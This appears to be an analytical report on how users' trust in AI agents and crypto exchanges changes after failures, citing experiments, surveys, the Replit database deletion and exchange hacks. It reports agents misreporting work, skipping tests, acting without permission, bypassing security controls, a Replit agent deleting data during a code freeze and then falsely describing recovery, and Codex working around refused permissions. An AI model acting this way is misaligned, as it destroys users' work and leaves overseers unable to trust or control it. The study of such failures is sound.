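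Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the formula implied. When the formula implied a ten-point drop after a wrong answer, estimates fell by about five points on average. The result pools right and wrong answers, so it shows that participants learned slowly in general, not that they were especially tolerant of failure. It also doesn't fit the common reading of algorithm aversion, in which a few errors destroy trust.

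Delegation responded even less than belief. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more. Based on that association, a ten-point fall in someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy would lower a 50% chance of delegating to about 46%. If a failure should lower the estimate by six points but lowers it by only three, the chance of delegating the next task drops by about one percentage point. This is a rough calculation from averages, and the relationship was stronger for grammar than for images. It suggests why a failure can clearly affect answers to a trust questionnaire but barely change usage.

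Beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks. For every ten points higher participants rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, on the grounds that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. But it was the same AI, and a user who has watched it fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. The experiment cannot settle whether three or four points in ten is too much, since participants had no way of knowing how closely the AI's abilities were related.

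Operators in Muir and Moray's study kept their distrust to one component. The plant's pumps were visibly separate machines, whereas a chatbot presents everything through one interface. Other studies that Biswas and colleagues cite found that distrust can spread even to unrelated algorithms. If an agent handles both email and payments, a failure at one could therefore lead someone to stop using it for both, or a run of good emails could make them too relaxed about payments.

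The experiment has some limits. The AI always had the same accuracy on a given task, so reactions to an AI that was usually wrong are hard to separate from reactions to grammar questions. A wrong answer cost participants at most a small part of a £3 bonus. They also learned the truth immediately and for certain, which users of agents often do not.

### Reports that do not move

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data to see whether the average of one half meant that everybody updated by half, or that some estimates moved fully and others stayed where they were. Participants left their estimates unchanged after 67.3% of trials. Across all trials in this analysis, estimates moved 0.494 times as far as the formula implied, but those that changed moved 0.949 times as far.

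Most reports didn't move at all, so "half as much as they should" describes a typical trial poorly. If the third of reports that moved had been a random third, the overall figure would have been about 0.31. It was higher because reports tended to move when the formula gave a larger change. The figure of 0.949 doesn't show that a third of people are nearly ideal learners, because the same person might move their estimate on one trial and leave it alone on the next. It also excludes trials where the estimate should have moved and didn't.

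A user's belief can also change without changing the answer she reports. Suppose she thinks an AI is right 82% of the time, holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen it do 20 tasks, and rounds her answers to the nearest 10%. After the AI makes a mistake, her belief falls to 78%, as the formula predicts, but she reports 80% both before and after. Another participant might notice the error and mean to lower his estimate, but not bother to move the slider because he is on the 25th question. A third might not have changed her mind at all. All three give the same answer twice, so researchers can't distinguish these cases from the data.

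Rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because small changes add up. A second mistake would lower the first user's belief to just under 75%, so she would start reporting 70%. Yet some participants never changed their estimate during a task, or even in all 30 trials. Those who never changed it at all were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. Among people who changed their estimate at least once, the average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. The AI's answers had been about equally surprising to both groups, so the people who never changed their estimate had as much reason to do so.

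Participants may have stopped learning from the system's errors, or only stopped reporting what they learned. The difference affects how a company should interpret its own surveys. If trust scores stay flat after an incident, users may have ignored it, or their trust may have changed too little for the questionnaire to detect.

### Rare losses, experienced and described

Most of these experiments show people many errors, but serious agent failures are rare, and people judge rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among students who were told the odds, 64% chose the certain loss. Other students had to learn the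 odds by pressing two buttons as often as they liked and seeing what came up, and only 28% of them chose the certain loss.

Much of the explanation is that people take small samples. Students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total. Someone who presses the risky button seven times will miss a one-in-ten loss almost half the time, and has little reason to fear a loss they have never seen. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that this sampling error explains the gap, without assuming that people are especially insensitive to rare events they have seen.

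The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose an agent destroys something important in one task out of 200, and each user has given it 50 tasks. About 78% of users will have seen no loss, and if they go by experience alone, they will think the agent is safer than it is. The other 22% will have seen at least one loss in 50 tasks, which is at least four times the true rate, and may think the agent is more dangerous than it is.

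Unlike the students in the description group, people who only read about a failure, such as the PocketOS deletion, seldom learn the odds, because incident reports rarely give them. They may give the event too much weight because it is vivid, or dismiss it because it happened to someone who seems less careful than they are.

### Quitting stops the learning

A user who stops delegating after a failure also stops learning how well the agent works. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. Their simulations showed that learners who avoid whatever has gone badly become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even when those options are good.

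Even users who update perfectly on the evidence can quit after an early failure and keep underrating the agent. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of tasks, and every user starts with that estimate, as if they had already seen one failure in 20 tasks. They stop using the agent if their estimate rises above 8%. A user whose first task fails now estimates 2/21, or 9.5%, and quits. Five successful tasks would have brought the estimate back below 8%, but this user will never see them. A user whose first failure comes after 20 successful tasks estimates 2/41, or 4.9%, and continues. About 19% of users will see a failure in their first four tasks and quit. They all end up thinking the agent is worse than it is, and because they have stopped using it, they get no new evidence to correct their estimate.

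Users who are too optimistic about an agent keep delegating to it, so they eventually see its failures and can correct their view. If the vendor then cuts the failure rate to 0.5%, people still using the agent can learn of the improvement from experience, but those who quit have to rely on what others tell them.

Lee and See describe the same trap in automation, which they say depends on the kind of system. People who ignore an advice system can still see whether its advice was right, but people working a pump by hand can't see how well its automatic controller would have done. Lee and See suggest that this may be why trust does not fully recover when automation improves. Delegated agents are like the pump controller in this respect. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer even when they had chosen to answer for themselves, so participants could always see how well the AI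 was doing. The experiment therefore probably understates how long distrust of an agent would last.

### When to expect too much reaction, or none

How people react to an error depends heavily on what they expected beforehand. Lee and See cite evidence that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it isn't. In *The Belief Update Gate*, people were more likely to change their estimates of the AI when its answer was more surprising, and somewhat more likely to change them after an error than after an equally surprising success. But people who already rated the AI highly were less likely to change their estimates. AI literacy, general trust in automation and enjoyment of hard thinking did not separately predict whose estimates stayed the same throughout a task, so it would be difficult to know in advance which users will ignore a failure.

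How much people still trust a system after it fails affects how they treat its next answers. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 cases with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, and asked after each case how much they trusted it. The study looked at cases where the doctor had first reached a different diagnosis from the AI. In these cases, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The study did not assign trust at random, so differences between doctors or cases may explain some of the gap. Still, doctors who lose trust after one error seem likely to reject good advice, and those who still trust the AI after several errors may accept bad advice.

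Circumstances can affect whether people rely on a system more than their trust in it does. Riley's students relied on automation more when they were busy, and Robinette's participants followed a robot they had reason to doubt when they thought the building was on fire. The people who abandoned a good algorithm in Dietvorst's experiments could freely switch to a human forecaster. New users are therefore likely to overreact most when they expect an agent to be perfect, see it fail badly at something simple, and can easily do the work another way. An experienced user with a deadline, a long record of success and no substitute may not react at all, even if the failure shows that the agent could do serious harm, such as emptying a bank account.

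## What users of AI agents do after an agent damages their work

People in most of those experiments risked a few points or part of a small bonus, while users of real agents risk their own files, money and reputations. Mittal and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, studied how these users respond when an agent fails. They first took 6,623 instances of failure from Reddit posts and sorted them into 23 types in seven groups.

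| Group of failures | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running on, overspending or stopping early | 29.0% | The agent keeps going without making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | It reports an edit that it never made |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | It takes a drastic step without asking |
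| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | It gives in to the user against the evidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | It skips the tests it was meant to pass |

Few of these reports concern damage in the ordinary sense. The most common type, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without getting anywhere, which wastes time and usage fees. The types that seem most likely to destroy something or open a security hole were working outside the task, taking consequential steps without asking, and bypassing security controls, which together made up 13%. Mittal and colleagues also left out cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task.

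### Why people who have had a failure seem calmer

Seventy-three frequent users rated these failures on five-point scales. Those who had experienced a type of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than those who had only thought it plausible, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues suggest that failures seem less serious to experienced users because they know practical remedies. If so, people who only read about failures may be more worried than they need to be.

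The comparison can't establish this, because it is between different people at one point in time. Suppose half of all users would rate their willingness to delegate at 4 and half at 2, for an average of 3. After a failure, nobody's rating changes, but the users at 2 stop using agents and the users at 4 continue. A survey of current users would then find an average of 4 among people who had experienced a failure and 3 among people who hadn't. That gap is larger than the one Mittal and colleagues found, although the failure made nobody more willing to delegate. Their participants were still using agents, averaging 4.73 on a five-point scale of how often they did so.

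The failures that people had experienced may also have been milder. Of the 17 people who rated an agent giving in to them against the evidence, 15 had experienced this. Only 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose information. The statistical model allowed for differences between types of failure, so this can't explain the gap by itself. But the model could not allow for differences within a type. Two people may read the same short scenario and rate the same type of failure, but one may remember an agent tidying a file outside its task while the other imagines an agent deleting a folder.

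People who had experienced a failure also rated it 0.48 points easier to notice. But anyone who experienced a failure without noticing it would have answered that they had never experienced it. This problem is probably worst for serious failures, since participants expected the failures they judged most severe to be the hardest to notice.

Participants were much less relaxed about the worst failures. They rated an agent bypassing a security control 4.24 for seriousness, and their willingness to delegate after it averaged 2.14. However, 12 of the 17 people who rated this failure had never experienced it, so these scores mostly show what people expect they would do.

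### What they change afterwards

Participants also described longer-term changes they had made or would make. The most common was giving the agent new instructions, which made up 36% of the changes. People tended to restrict the agent's permissions when it had misjudged its authority, and to check more of its work by hand when it had misreported its work or gamed a goal.

People who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to restrict permissions, while people who had experienced one favoured new instructions and more checking. Mittal and colleagues call the second group more pragmatic. That is fair for checking, but new instructions take little effort partly because they don't guarantee that the agent will follow them. Ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common type of failure on Reddit, at 13.0% of instances, and written rules did not prevent the deletion at PocketOS.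 Agents may be getting better at this, since the share of reports about not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over 18 months. But the share could also have fallen because other complaints grew faster, and complaints about agents running on or overspending did grow.

Participant P034 found that an agent had changed more than it should have. P034 used version control to discard all of the agent's changes, then made the fix by hand. Afterwards, P034 wrote explicit limits into each request and reviewed every change before saving it, instead of relying on the agent's summary. Yet P034 called the failure "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Participant P053 also discarded an agent's work, and now sets time limits and requires approval before the agent expands a task. P053 rated the failure "not at all serious".

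Asking these two users how serious the failure was would tell a company nothing about the work they had to discard, or that both had responded sensibly. They kept delegating but started checking the agent's work, which is the recommended response under the benchmark when a failure moderately raises the estimated risk.

Some users impose hard limits. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten women who had built or modified AI companions with memory and tools, nine of whom described the agent as a romantic partner. After P1's agent modified files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, she restricted it to read-only permissions. When P9 found that her agent had disclosed her occupation in a forum post, she asked it to delete and revise the post. The agent generally consulted her after that, but only by agreement. Her protection therefore depends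 on the agent continuing to comply, whereas P1's read-only setting works without the agent's cooperation if the computer enforces it.

Smaller failures led two other women to cut back further than P1 did. P7's agent kept choosing the wrong tools. She tried shorter prompts and fewer tools but never found the cause, and she eventually lost patience and moved much of her use from Claude to GPT. P2 stopped using her self-built system for a time when it no longer behaved like the personality she knew, though she was also busy with other things. Feng and colleagues chose people with a lasting attachment to their agents, which makes it notable that two of the ten cut back at all. Their reasons suggest that repeated nuisances can drive people away when a single damaging event does not, although four people are too few to establish a pattern.

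Restricting permissions has its own weaknesses. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a software practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed. Another practitioner refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped requesting permission and continued the work in a different way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. Read-only access would have prevented the first problem, but an agent that cannot edit anything is little use for writing software.

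### Regretting a task that went well

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user accepts that an agent acted competently but wishes it had waited for explicit permission. All 20 students in their study named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, though most thought the email itself was adequate. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a safeguard should have stopped it from sending the email before a person had reviewed the text. A company that searched the agent's logs for errors would not find this complaint, because the logs would show that the agent carried out a request.

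Every student did the tasks in the same order, which gives a rough picture of how trust changed after the email task. Average trust was 3.90 out of 5 on the first task, finding a deadline in a folder of documents. It fell to 3.10 on the second, the email, then rose to 3.95 on the third, comparing internship offers. The students' wish for the agent to ask first rose from 2.85 to 4.65, then fell to 2.50. So within minutes of an action that worried all of them, the students trusted the same agent with a different kind of task as much as before.

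This reaction is narrower than the spillover between tasks that Biswas and colleagues found. The students may have doubted whether the agent should have acted, but not whether it was competent, so they would have had little reason to distrust its advice about internships. But the third task required only advice. A task that required sending a second email would have been a better test of whether trust had recovered.

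When the session ended, no student ruled out using the agent again. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Fifteen wanted better previews before it acted, and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. The students were stating intentions, and they had used a test email account and made-up documents. Pochampally and colleagues point out that this version of the agent sent emails without showing them first, so the students were reacting partly to that design.

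### Approvals and interruptions in ordinary use

Previews and confirmation prompts only help if people keep reading them. The best data on this come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits when people use it more. In its February 2026 figures, experienced users auto-approved about twice the share of sessions that new users did, but also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, whereas The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

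A user who is watching can stop an agent that is straying from its task but may be too slow to stop a single destructive command. The median turn, which is one stretch of work by the agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and the PocketOS deletion took nine. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

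The February figures don't show that individual users become more permissive. Suppose 1,000 people sign up and use the agent equally often, with 200 auto-approving every session and 800 never doing so. If 150 of the auto-approvers and 225 of the others are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate will have doubled from 20% to 40% without anyone changing a setting. The later figure would exclude users from either group who left because the agent destroyed something.

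Users often approve prompts with little scrutiny. Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts. This may be because a plan describes the whole task, so users can compare it with what they wanted, while a prompt shows one command out of context.

Many users have also turned off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A user who decides to read prompts more carefully after a failure would also have to find and undo any old setting that keeps prompts from appearing.

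Users' extra care after a failure may also fade. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, about 17% refused the planted dangerous command early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. If a failure made a user as alert as those testers were at the start, the user would still approve about five in six dangerous commands, and more as the session went on. However, the testers had not just lost anything. Someone who had lost a database the week before might check commands much more carefully, but the experiment didn't measure how much more or for how long.

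In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The testers' results make the first figure hard to believe, unless people are far more careful with their own projects. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had grown more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Another had been concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

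Doubts about agents don't reliably lead to closer checking either. In the same survey, 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, and 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. These could be mostly different people, but one interviewee, P08, fitted both descriptions. P08 trusted the tool but added, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". With three hours to a deadline, P08 would have the agent generate the code, test that it worked and ship it without reading it.

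None of these figures compares the same users before and after an incident. If incidents are rare, overall rates would barely change even if affected users reacted strongly. For example, if 1% of users lost data and all of them stopped auto-approving, an overall auto-approval rate of 40% would fall only to about 39.6%.

### Jason Lemkin and Replit

Individual cases can show a change that averages hide, and Jason Lemkin's is unusually easy to follow because he has written about it for more than a year. Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, which holds events for software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app on Replit, a platform where people describe the software they want and an agent writes it. SFist (2025) reported that the agent deleted his database even though he had declared a code freeze, which meant that it should change nothing. The agent's messages then wrongly described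 the data as unrecoverable, but it was restored from a backup.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database. Many of the other details come from Lemkin's side. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The Stack, a technology publication, wrote that Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts and that the term "production" overstated the status of a quickly built pet project's database. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, responded that it had panicked. This response is poor evidence of the cause, because the agent had also given a false account of the backups.

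NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Within 72 hours he announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and keep the agent out of the latter by default. SaaStr's account describes these fixes at length but doesn't mention a refund, so it is unclear whether Replit paid it.

Lemkin's statements about Replit that week were mixed. Tom's Hardware reported that he would not trust Replit with any further projects. On 20 July he called the fixes "mega improvements". On 22 July he wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted", but that he would keep using Replit's app, though he was neither loyal to the company nor a fan of it. The first reason he gave was that he knew the app. He had tried a leading competitor the day before. His answers to a trust questionnaire could have been very different depending on the day, but he decided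 to keep using the product.

That decision was defensible because separating the databases closed the route the agent had used to reach live data, which made the July failure weaker evidence about later risk. But the repair was incomplete because, according to SaaStr's account, users still couldn't enforce a code freeze on Replit or any similar platform. SaaStr advised companies to use such tools for prototypes and non-critical apps, and to keep traditional methods for anything their business depended on.

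Within months, Lemkin's own use had gone well beyond this advice. In a late 2025 talk at Replit, which SaaStr (2025) adapted into an article, he said he had built more than ten apps in live use, that people had used them over 750,000 times, and that the agent was now part of his team. The article says his first attempt "didn't go well", because the app was too complex and the agent too immature, but it doesn't mention the deleted database. By 2026, SaaStr was running much of its marketing and customer service through agents built on Replit, and Masad appeared on stage at its conference.

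These are Lemkin's own figures, and by then he had a public association with Replit. The usage counts show that people want the apps, but they don't measure how often the agent exceeds its instructions or how much damage it could do. Lemkin may still be right to delegate more, because he had months of further experience, Replit had released newer versions of the agent, and he puts the cost of the two main agents at about $257 a month, far less than an employee's salary. A larger benefit can justify more delegation even if the risk stays the same.

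One of these agents emailed 331 investors about the 2026 conference with what SaaStr called "zero send failures". This means that every email went out, but some could still have been wrong. Sending email was the task that Pochampally's students most wanted to approve before an agent did it. SaaStr's article describes the instructions Lemkin gave for one of the emails, but doesn't mention whether anyone read the others before the agent sent them.

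## What customers do after a crypto exchange is hacked or collapses

Lemkin is one customer of one company, but when a crypto exchange fails, millions of customers hear about it within hours, and public ledgers record some of what they do next.

A customer's balance at a custodial exchange is an entry in the company's books. Only the exchange can move the coins, because it holds the private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. It keeps some coins in online "hot" wallets for everyday withdrawals and others in offline "cold" wallets. A thief who gains control of a wallet can empty it for good, but the exchange still owes customers their full balances. Suppose it owes $1 billion, holds exactly that much and loses $100 million. If it keeps paying withdrawals in full, the last customers in the queue, with $100 million between them, get nothing. A customer with $10,000 on deposit and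 a 5% chance of losing a tenth of it has an expected loss of $50, which may be more than the withdrawal fee. *Crypto exchange hacks expose a second danger* (Sandle, 2026) points out that the resulting rush to withdraw can be a harder test for an exchange than the theft.

### Following users of other exchanges after FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022 after its founders had taken about $9 billion of customers' money for risky investments. In *From CeFi to DeFi*, Ding, Ding and Lin (2025) studied what customers of other exchanges did next. They found 32 million Ethereum addresses that had transacted with 1,114 wallet addresses belonging to exchanges. Because one person can have many addresses, they grouped wallets that sent coins to the same deposit address. Exchanges usually give each customer a personal deposit address, so these wallets probably belong to the same person. This gave about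 8 million users, from whom they sampled 400,000.

Ding and colleagues then made a difference-in-differences comparison between two groups, matched one to one on wealth, experience and earlier use of exchanges. The exposed group had more than $100, and more than half of their coins, on exchanges in October 2022. The comparison group met only one of these conditions or neither. The researchers left out people who kept half or more of their assets at FTX, to separate the effect of learning about a risk from that of losing money.

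In November, exposed users made 0.43 fewer transactions with exchanges than expected from the comparison, a fall of 22.6% relative to the average of 1.89 a month. Their transactions returned to the earlier level within about three months, and the average gap from December to June was almost exactly zero.

These transactions are mostly deposits and withdrawals, because trades inside an exchange never reach the blockchain. They are therefore weak evidence that customers panicked briefly and then forgot. Someone who emptied an account in November counts as active that month. A customer who left coins on the exchange and never touched them again counts as having cut back completely, even though the exchange could still lose all of those coins.

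The three-month recovery was also measured only among the 37,459 users who stayed active throughout, so it leaves out the people who reacted most strongly. In a larger group of 119,109 exchange users, 35% became inactive or left after the collapse. That figure has no comparison group, and many of these users might have left anyway. But exposed users were more likely to leave than comparison users, especially one month after the collapse.

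Comparison users had heard about FTX too, so 22.6% is only the extra reaction of people with more to lose.

### Larger exchanges and proof of reserves

Many customers who stayed in crypto switched exchanges. Users of small exchanges became 4.9 percentage points less likely to use a small exchange in a given month, and 0.7 points more likely to use a large one. Exchanges that had ranked in the top three before the collapse gained about 0.9 points of market share.

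Users also came to favour exchanges that published proof of reserves, evidence that an exchange controls wallets holding a certain amount of coins. Many exchanges began publishing it after FTX failed. In November, exposed users cut back more at exchanges that published their reserves (by 0.38 transactions) than at those that did not (0.19). But in later months, their transactions rose by 0.33 a month at exchanges with published reserves and fell by 0.59 at the rest. Exchanges choose whether to publish, so customers may have been responding to something else about the ones that did.

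Neither size nor proof of reserves shows that an exchange is solvent. FTX was the second or third largest exchange in the world before it collapsed. Proof of reserves usually covers what an exchange holds but not what it owes, so an exchange that shows $5 billion in coins is still insolvent if it owes customers $6 billion. The exchange may also have borrowed against those coins.

The kind of coin an exchange holds in reserve also matters. In December 2023, Insurance Journal reported that HTX, an exchange linked to the entrepreneur Justin Sun, held about a third of its reserves in bitcoin and about 58% in three tokens connected with Sun or HTX. Tokens like these could lose value in a run on HTX, when it would need to sell them. Even an exchange with ample bitcoin reserves can lose them to theft the next day.

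Ding and colleagues therefore describe customers as relying on misleading signals. That is fair for fraud like FTX's, which a large exchange can commit as easily as a small one. It is too harsh for theft, because a large exchange is more likely to be able to cover the loss.

### What an explanation changed

Few exposed users moved to decentralized exchanges, which are blockchain programs that let people trade without handing over their coins. Exposed users' use of these exchanges fell by about 20% relative to the comparison group. To find out why, Ding and colleagues ran a survey experiment in August 2025 with 823 Americans who had traded crypto. They asked participants to imagine being customers of Binance, the largest exchange, and gave them a neutral description of FTX's collapse. One randomly chosen group also learned that FTX had misused customers' money, and another read about decentralized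 exchanges, including that they are harder to set up. A third group got both pieces of information, and the rest got neither. Everyone then chose whether to stay, switch or quit.

Learning why FTX failed did not significantly change people's choices, but it lowered the share who explained their choice by saying that all exchanges were problematic by 7.7 percentage points. The cause they read about, a company misusing coins it held for customers, could recur at any custodial exchange. Participants may have seen it as a problem with FTX rather than a risk of the custodial arrangement they used themselves.

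Reading about decentralized exchanges raised the share of participants who chose one by 31.7 percentage points. Ding and colleagues conclude that people stayed mainly because they did not understand the alternative. The effect is probably much smaller outside a survey, since participants had just read about the option and did not have to move any money. In blockchain records, exposed users who already had experience with decentralized finance increased the share of assets in their own wallets by only 1.3 percentage points more than those without it.

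### Less trust, but the same wallet

Ledgers don't show what crypto users believe. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *I just have faith in my wallet to not mismanage my crypto*, asked users directly in 22 interviews and then in a survey of 430 people. They asked about custodial wallets, where an exchange holds the keys, and non-custodial wallets, where the user does. Learning about FTX lowered people's confidence in custodial wallets and raised it in non-custodial ones, and the difference between the two changes was large.

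Of the survey participants who had heard of FTX's collapse, 70.7% did not move any crypto to another wallet or into cash afterwards. Former FTX customers were more likely to move some, although their opinions had not changed significantly more than other people's.

The most important reason people gave for leaving their crypto on an exchange was that they had too little to bother moving it. This is often sensible. Someone with $500 on an exchange and a 1% chance each year of losing it has an expected loss of $5 a year, which hardly justifies an evening setting up a new wallet and a lasting risk of forgetting the recovery phrase. Among all respondents, 44.2% held less than $1,000.

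Other reasons are harder to defend. Some people mainly trusted their current exchange, but 52.5% of them used one that did not file regular financial statements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and more than a quarter kept all their crypto at such exchanges. These filings make it harder for an exchange to hide a shortfall, though they do not prove that it is secure. One interviewee had given FTX no thought because it "wasn't connected" to the exchange they used.

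Many users also did not know what risks they faced. Only 35.3% knew that with a custodial wallet the company holds the private key. Another 28.1% thought that the company and the user both held it, 18.1% thought that only the user did, and the rest did not know. Of those whose main reason for not moving was trust in their non-custodial wallet, 16.9% did not have one. These users could have learned from FTX that people should hold their own keys and still have done nothing, because they thought they already held theirs.

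These are people's recollections up to two years later, from an online panel whose members mostly held small sums. Still, they fit the blockchain data better than they first seem to, because average activity can fall by 22.6% when a minority change their behavior a lot and most carry on as before, and people can lose confidence in exchanges without closing an account.

### Nine thefts compared

If an exchange survives a hack, its customers can sometimes choose to stay, which FTX's customers could not do. Cases of hacked exchanges are therefore closer to the choice that an agent's user faces after a failure. Dashes mark missing figures.

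| Exchange | Stolen | Repayment | Normal withdrawals | Net outflow | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, 2014 | About $350m | Bitcoin repayments began in 2024 | Never | – | Closed |
| Bitfinex, 2016 | About $70m | Customers lost 36% and got tokens, redeemed by April 2017 | Within four weeks | – | Reopened |
| Coincheck, 2018 | $532m | Repaid by the company | First coins after about six weeks | – | Taken over by Monex |
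| Binance, 2019 | 7,000 bitcoins | In full, from its own fund | About a week | – | Largest exchange in 2026 |
| HTX, 2023 | $30m | Promised in full | Restarted within days | $258m in 15 days | Top 20 by volume |
| WazirX, 2024 | About $230m | Most at reopening, tokens for the rest | 15 months | – | Reopened |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.4–1.5bn | In full, quickly | Stayed open | "Massive", no total | Second largest before, third by mid-2025 |
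| Bitget, 2026 | $388m | From its own fund | Bitcoin after four days, the rest due after eight | $463m in 24 hours | – |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3bn | 98% replaced in a week | First coins after three days | $4.72bn in about two days | Share fell at first |

In the older cases, exchanges treated their customers in very different ways. More than two years after Mt. Gox closed, its customers had recovered nothing, according to Fortune's *Risk of Bitcoin Hacks and Losses Is Very Real* (2016). Bitfinex spread its loss across its customers, gave them credit tokens that they could convert into shares in its parent company, and was running again before the end of the month. Coincheck and Binance paid for the losses themselves.

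*Rebuilding Trust in Cryptocurrency Exchanges after Cyber-attacks* (Marella et al., 2021) compared reactions to seven hacks by analysing more than 500 posts on a bitcoin forum. Coincheck had the highest share of positive sentiment, at 69%, though one user complained that it had returned only $420 million of the $530 million stolen. Binance scored 54%. Bithumb and Bitstamp also compensated customers but scored only 35% and 24%. Marella and colleagues attribute these low scores partly to repeated attacks.

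Forum posts are a weak measure of what customers do, since many posters may never have had an account. They are also a poor guide to whether an exchange is safe. BitFloor and Bitcoinica scored 55% and 56%, and both closed within a year of the hacks.

### Bybit's recovery

Bybit is the best-documented case of an exchange that survived a very large theft. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from one of its cold wallets. *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history* (McGrath, 2025, Fortune) reports that customers made what chief executive Ben Zhou called "massive withdrawals", and that he responded that Bybit was solvent and could cover the loss. Bybit kept paying customers and announced, about nine hours after Zhou confirmed the theft, that it had handled more than 350,000 withdrawals.

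Most of the evidence for Bybit's recovery comes from work that Bybit paid for or helped to produce. Kaiko's *Bybit's Liquidity Resilience Post-Hack* (2025), which Bybit funded, measured market depth, the value of orders waiting to trade within 1% of the current price. Bitcoin's depth returned to its pre-hack level within 30 days. Depth for 30 large alternative coins recovered to just over 80% of its pre-hack level, and trading volumes took longer to recover. A report by Bybit and the analytics firm Glassnode, summarised in The Defiant's *Crypto Markets Passed $1.4B 'Stress Test' with Bybit Hack*, used open interest, the value of outstanding futures contracts. Open interest in ether contracts fell from $3.3 billion to $1.5 billion by early April and later rose to $3.9 billion, which Glassnode and Bybit interpret as a quick return of customers' confidence.

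Neither measure tracks ordinary customers' trust very well. Most of the waiting orders come from market makers, professional firms that earn money by always offering to buy and sell. They return when trading there is profitable, and they can limit what they keep on the exchange. The day before the theft, Bybit had also introduced a new kind of order that let institutions offer better prices to people trading by hand. Kaiko credits these orders with helping to stabilise the market, so part of the recovery may have been unrelated to how anyone judged Bybit's security. Market depth can also fall without a theft, as it did by 80% at Binance.US after the SEC sued the exchange in June 2023.

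Another problem with the open-interest figures is that they exaggerate the initial flight, because they are in dollars and the price of ether halved over the same period, from about $2,800 to $1,400. Measured in ether, open interest fell by only about 9%, from roughly 1.18 million to 1.07 million, compared with 55% in dollars. The later rise in dollars also needs to be corrected for changes in ether's price.

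Bybit's rankings suggest that it lost little or no lasting business. McGrath described it as the second-largest exchange by trading volume on the day of the theft, and The Defiant described it as the third-largest some months later. But rankings depend on who compiles them, and a company can drop one place because a rival grew.

### Two thefts in the autumn of 2026

Bitget and Binance both froze withdrawals after their thefts, which stops a run for a while but also hides how many people want to leave. Bitget halted them while assuring customers that all their funds were safe, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto exchange Bitget pauses withdrawals after US$350 million stolen in hack* (2026). When it began reopening four days after the theft, customers withdrew $463 million more than they deposited in 24 hours. Claims Journal's *Crypto Hack Spurs $463 Million in Customer Outflows at Bitget*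 (2026) reports that this was its largest one-day outflow in four years of records. It was about 8% of the $5.7 billion that Bitget still held. (The article puts it at more than 10%, which does not fit its own figures.)

On 29 October thieves stole $6.3 billion from Binance, apparently through an employee's compromised laptop. It was the largest cyber theft in history, and the FBI attributed it to North Korea. Binance promised to cover the whole loss and began restoring withdrawals on 1 November. After an initial spike, net withdrawals reached $4.72 billion by 3 November, or about 3% of customers' assets, according to a company statement in EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026).

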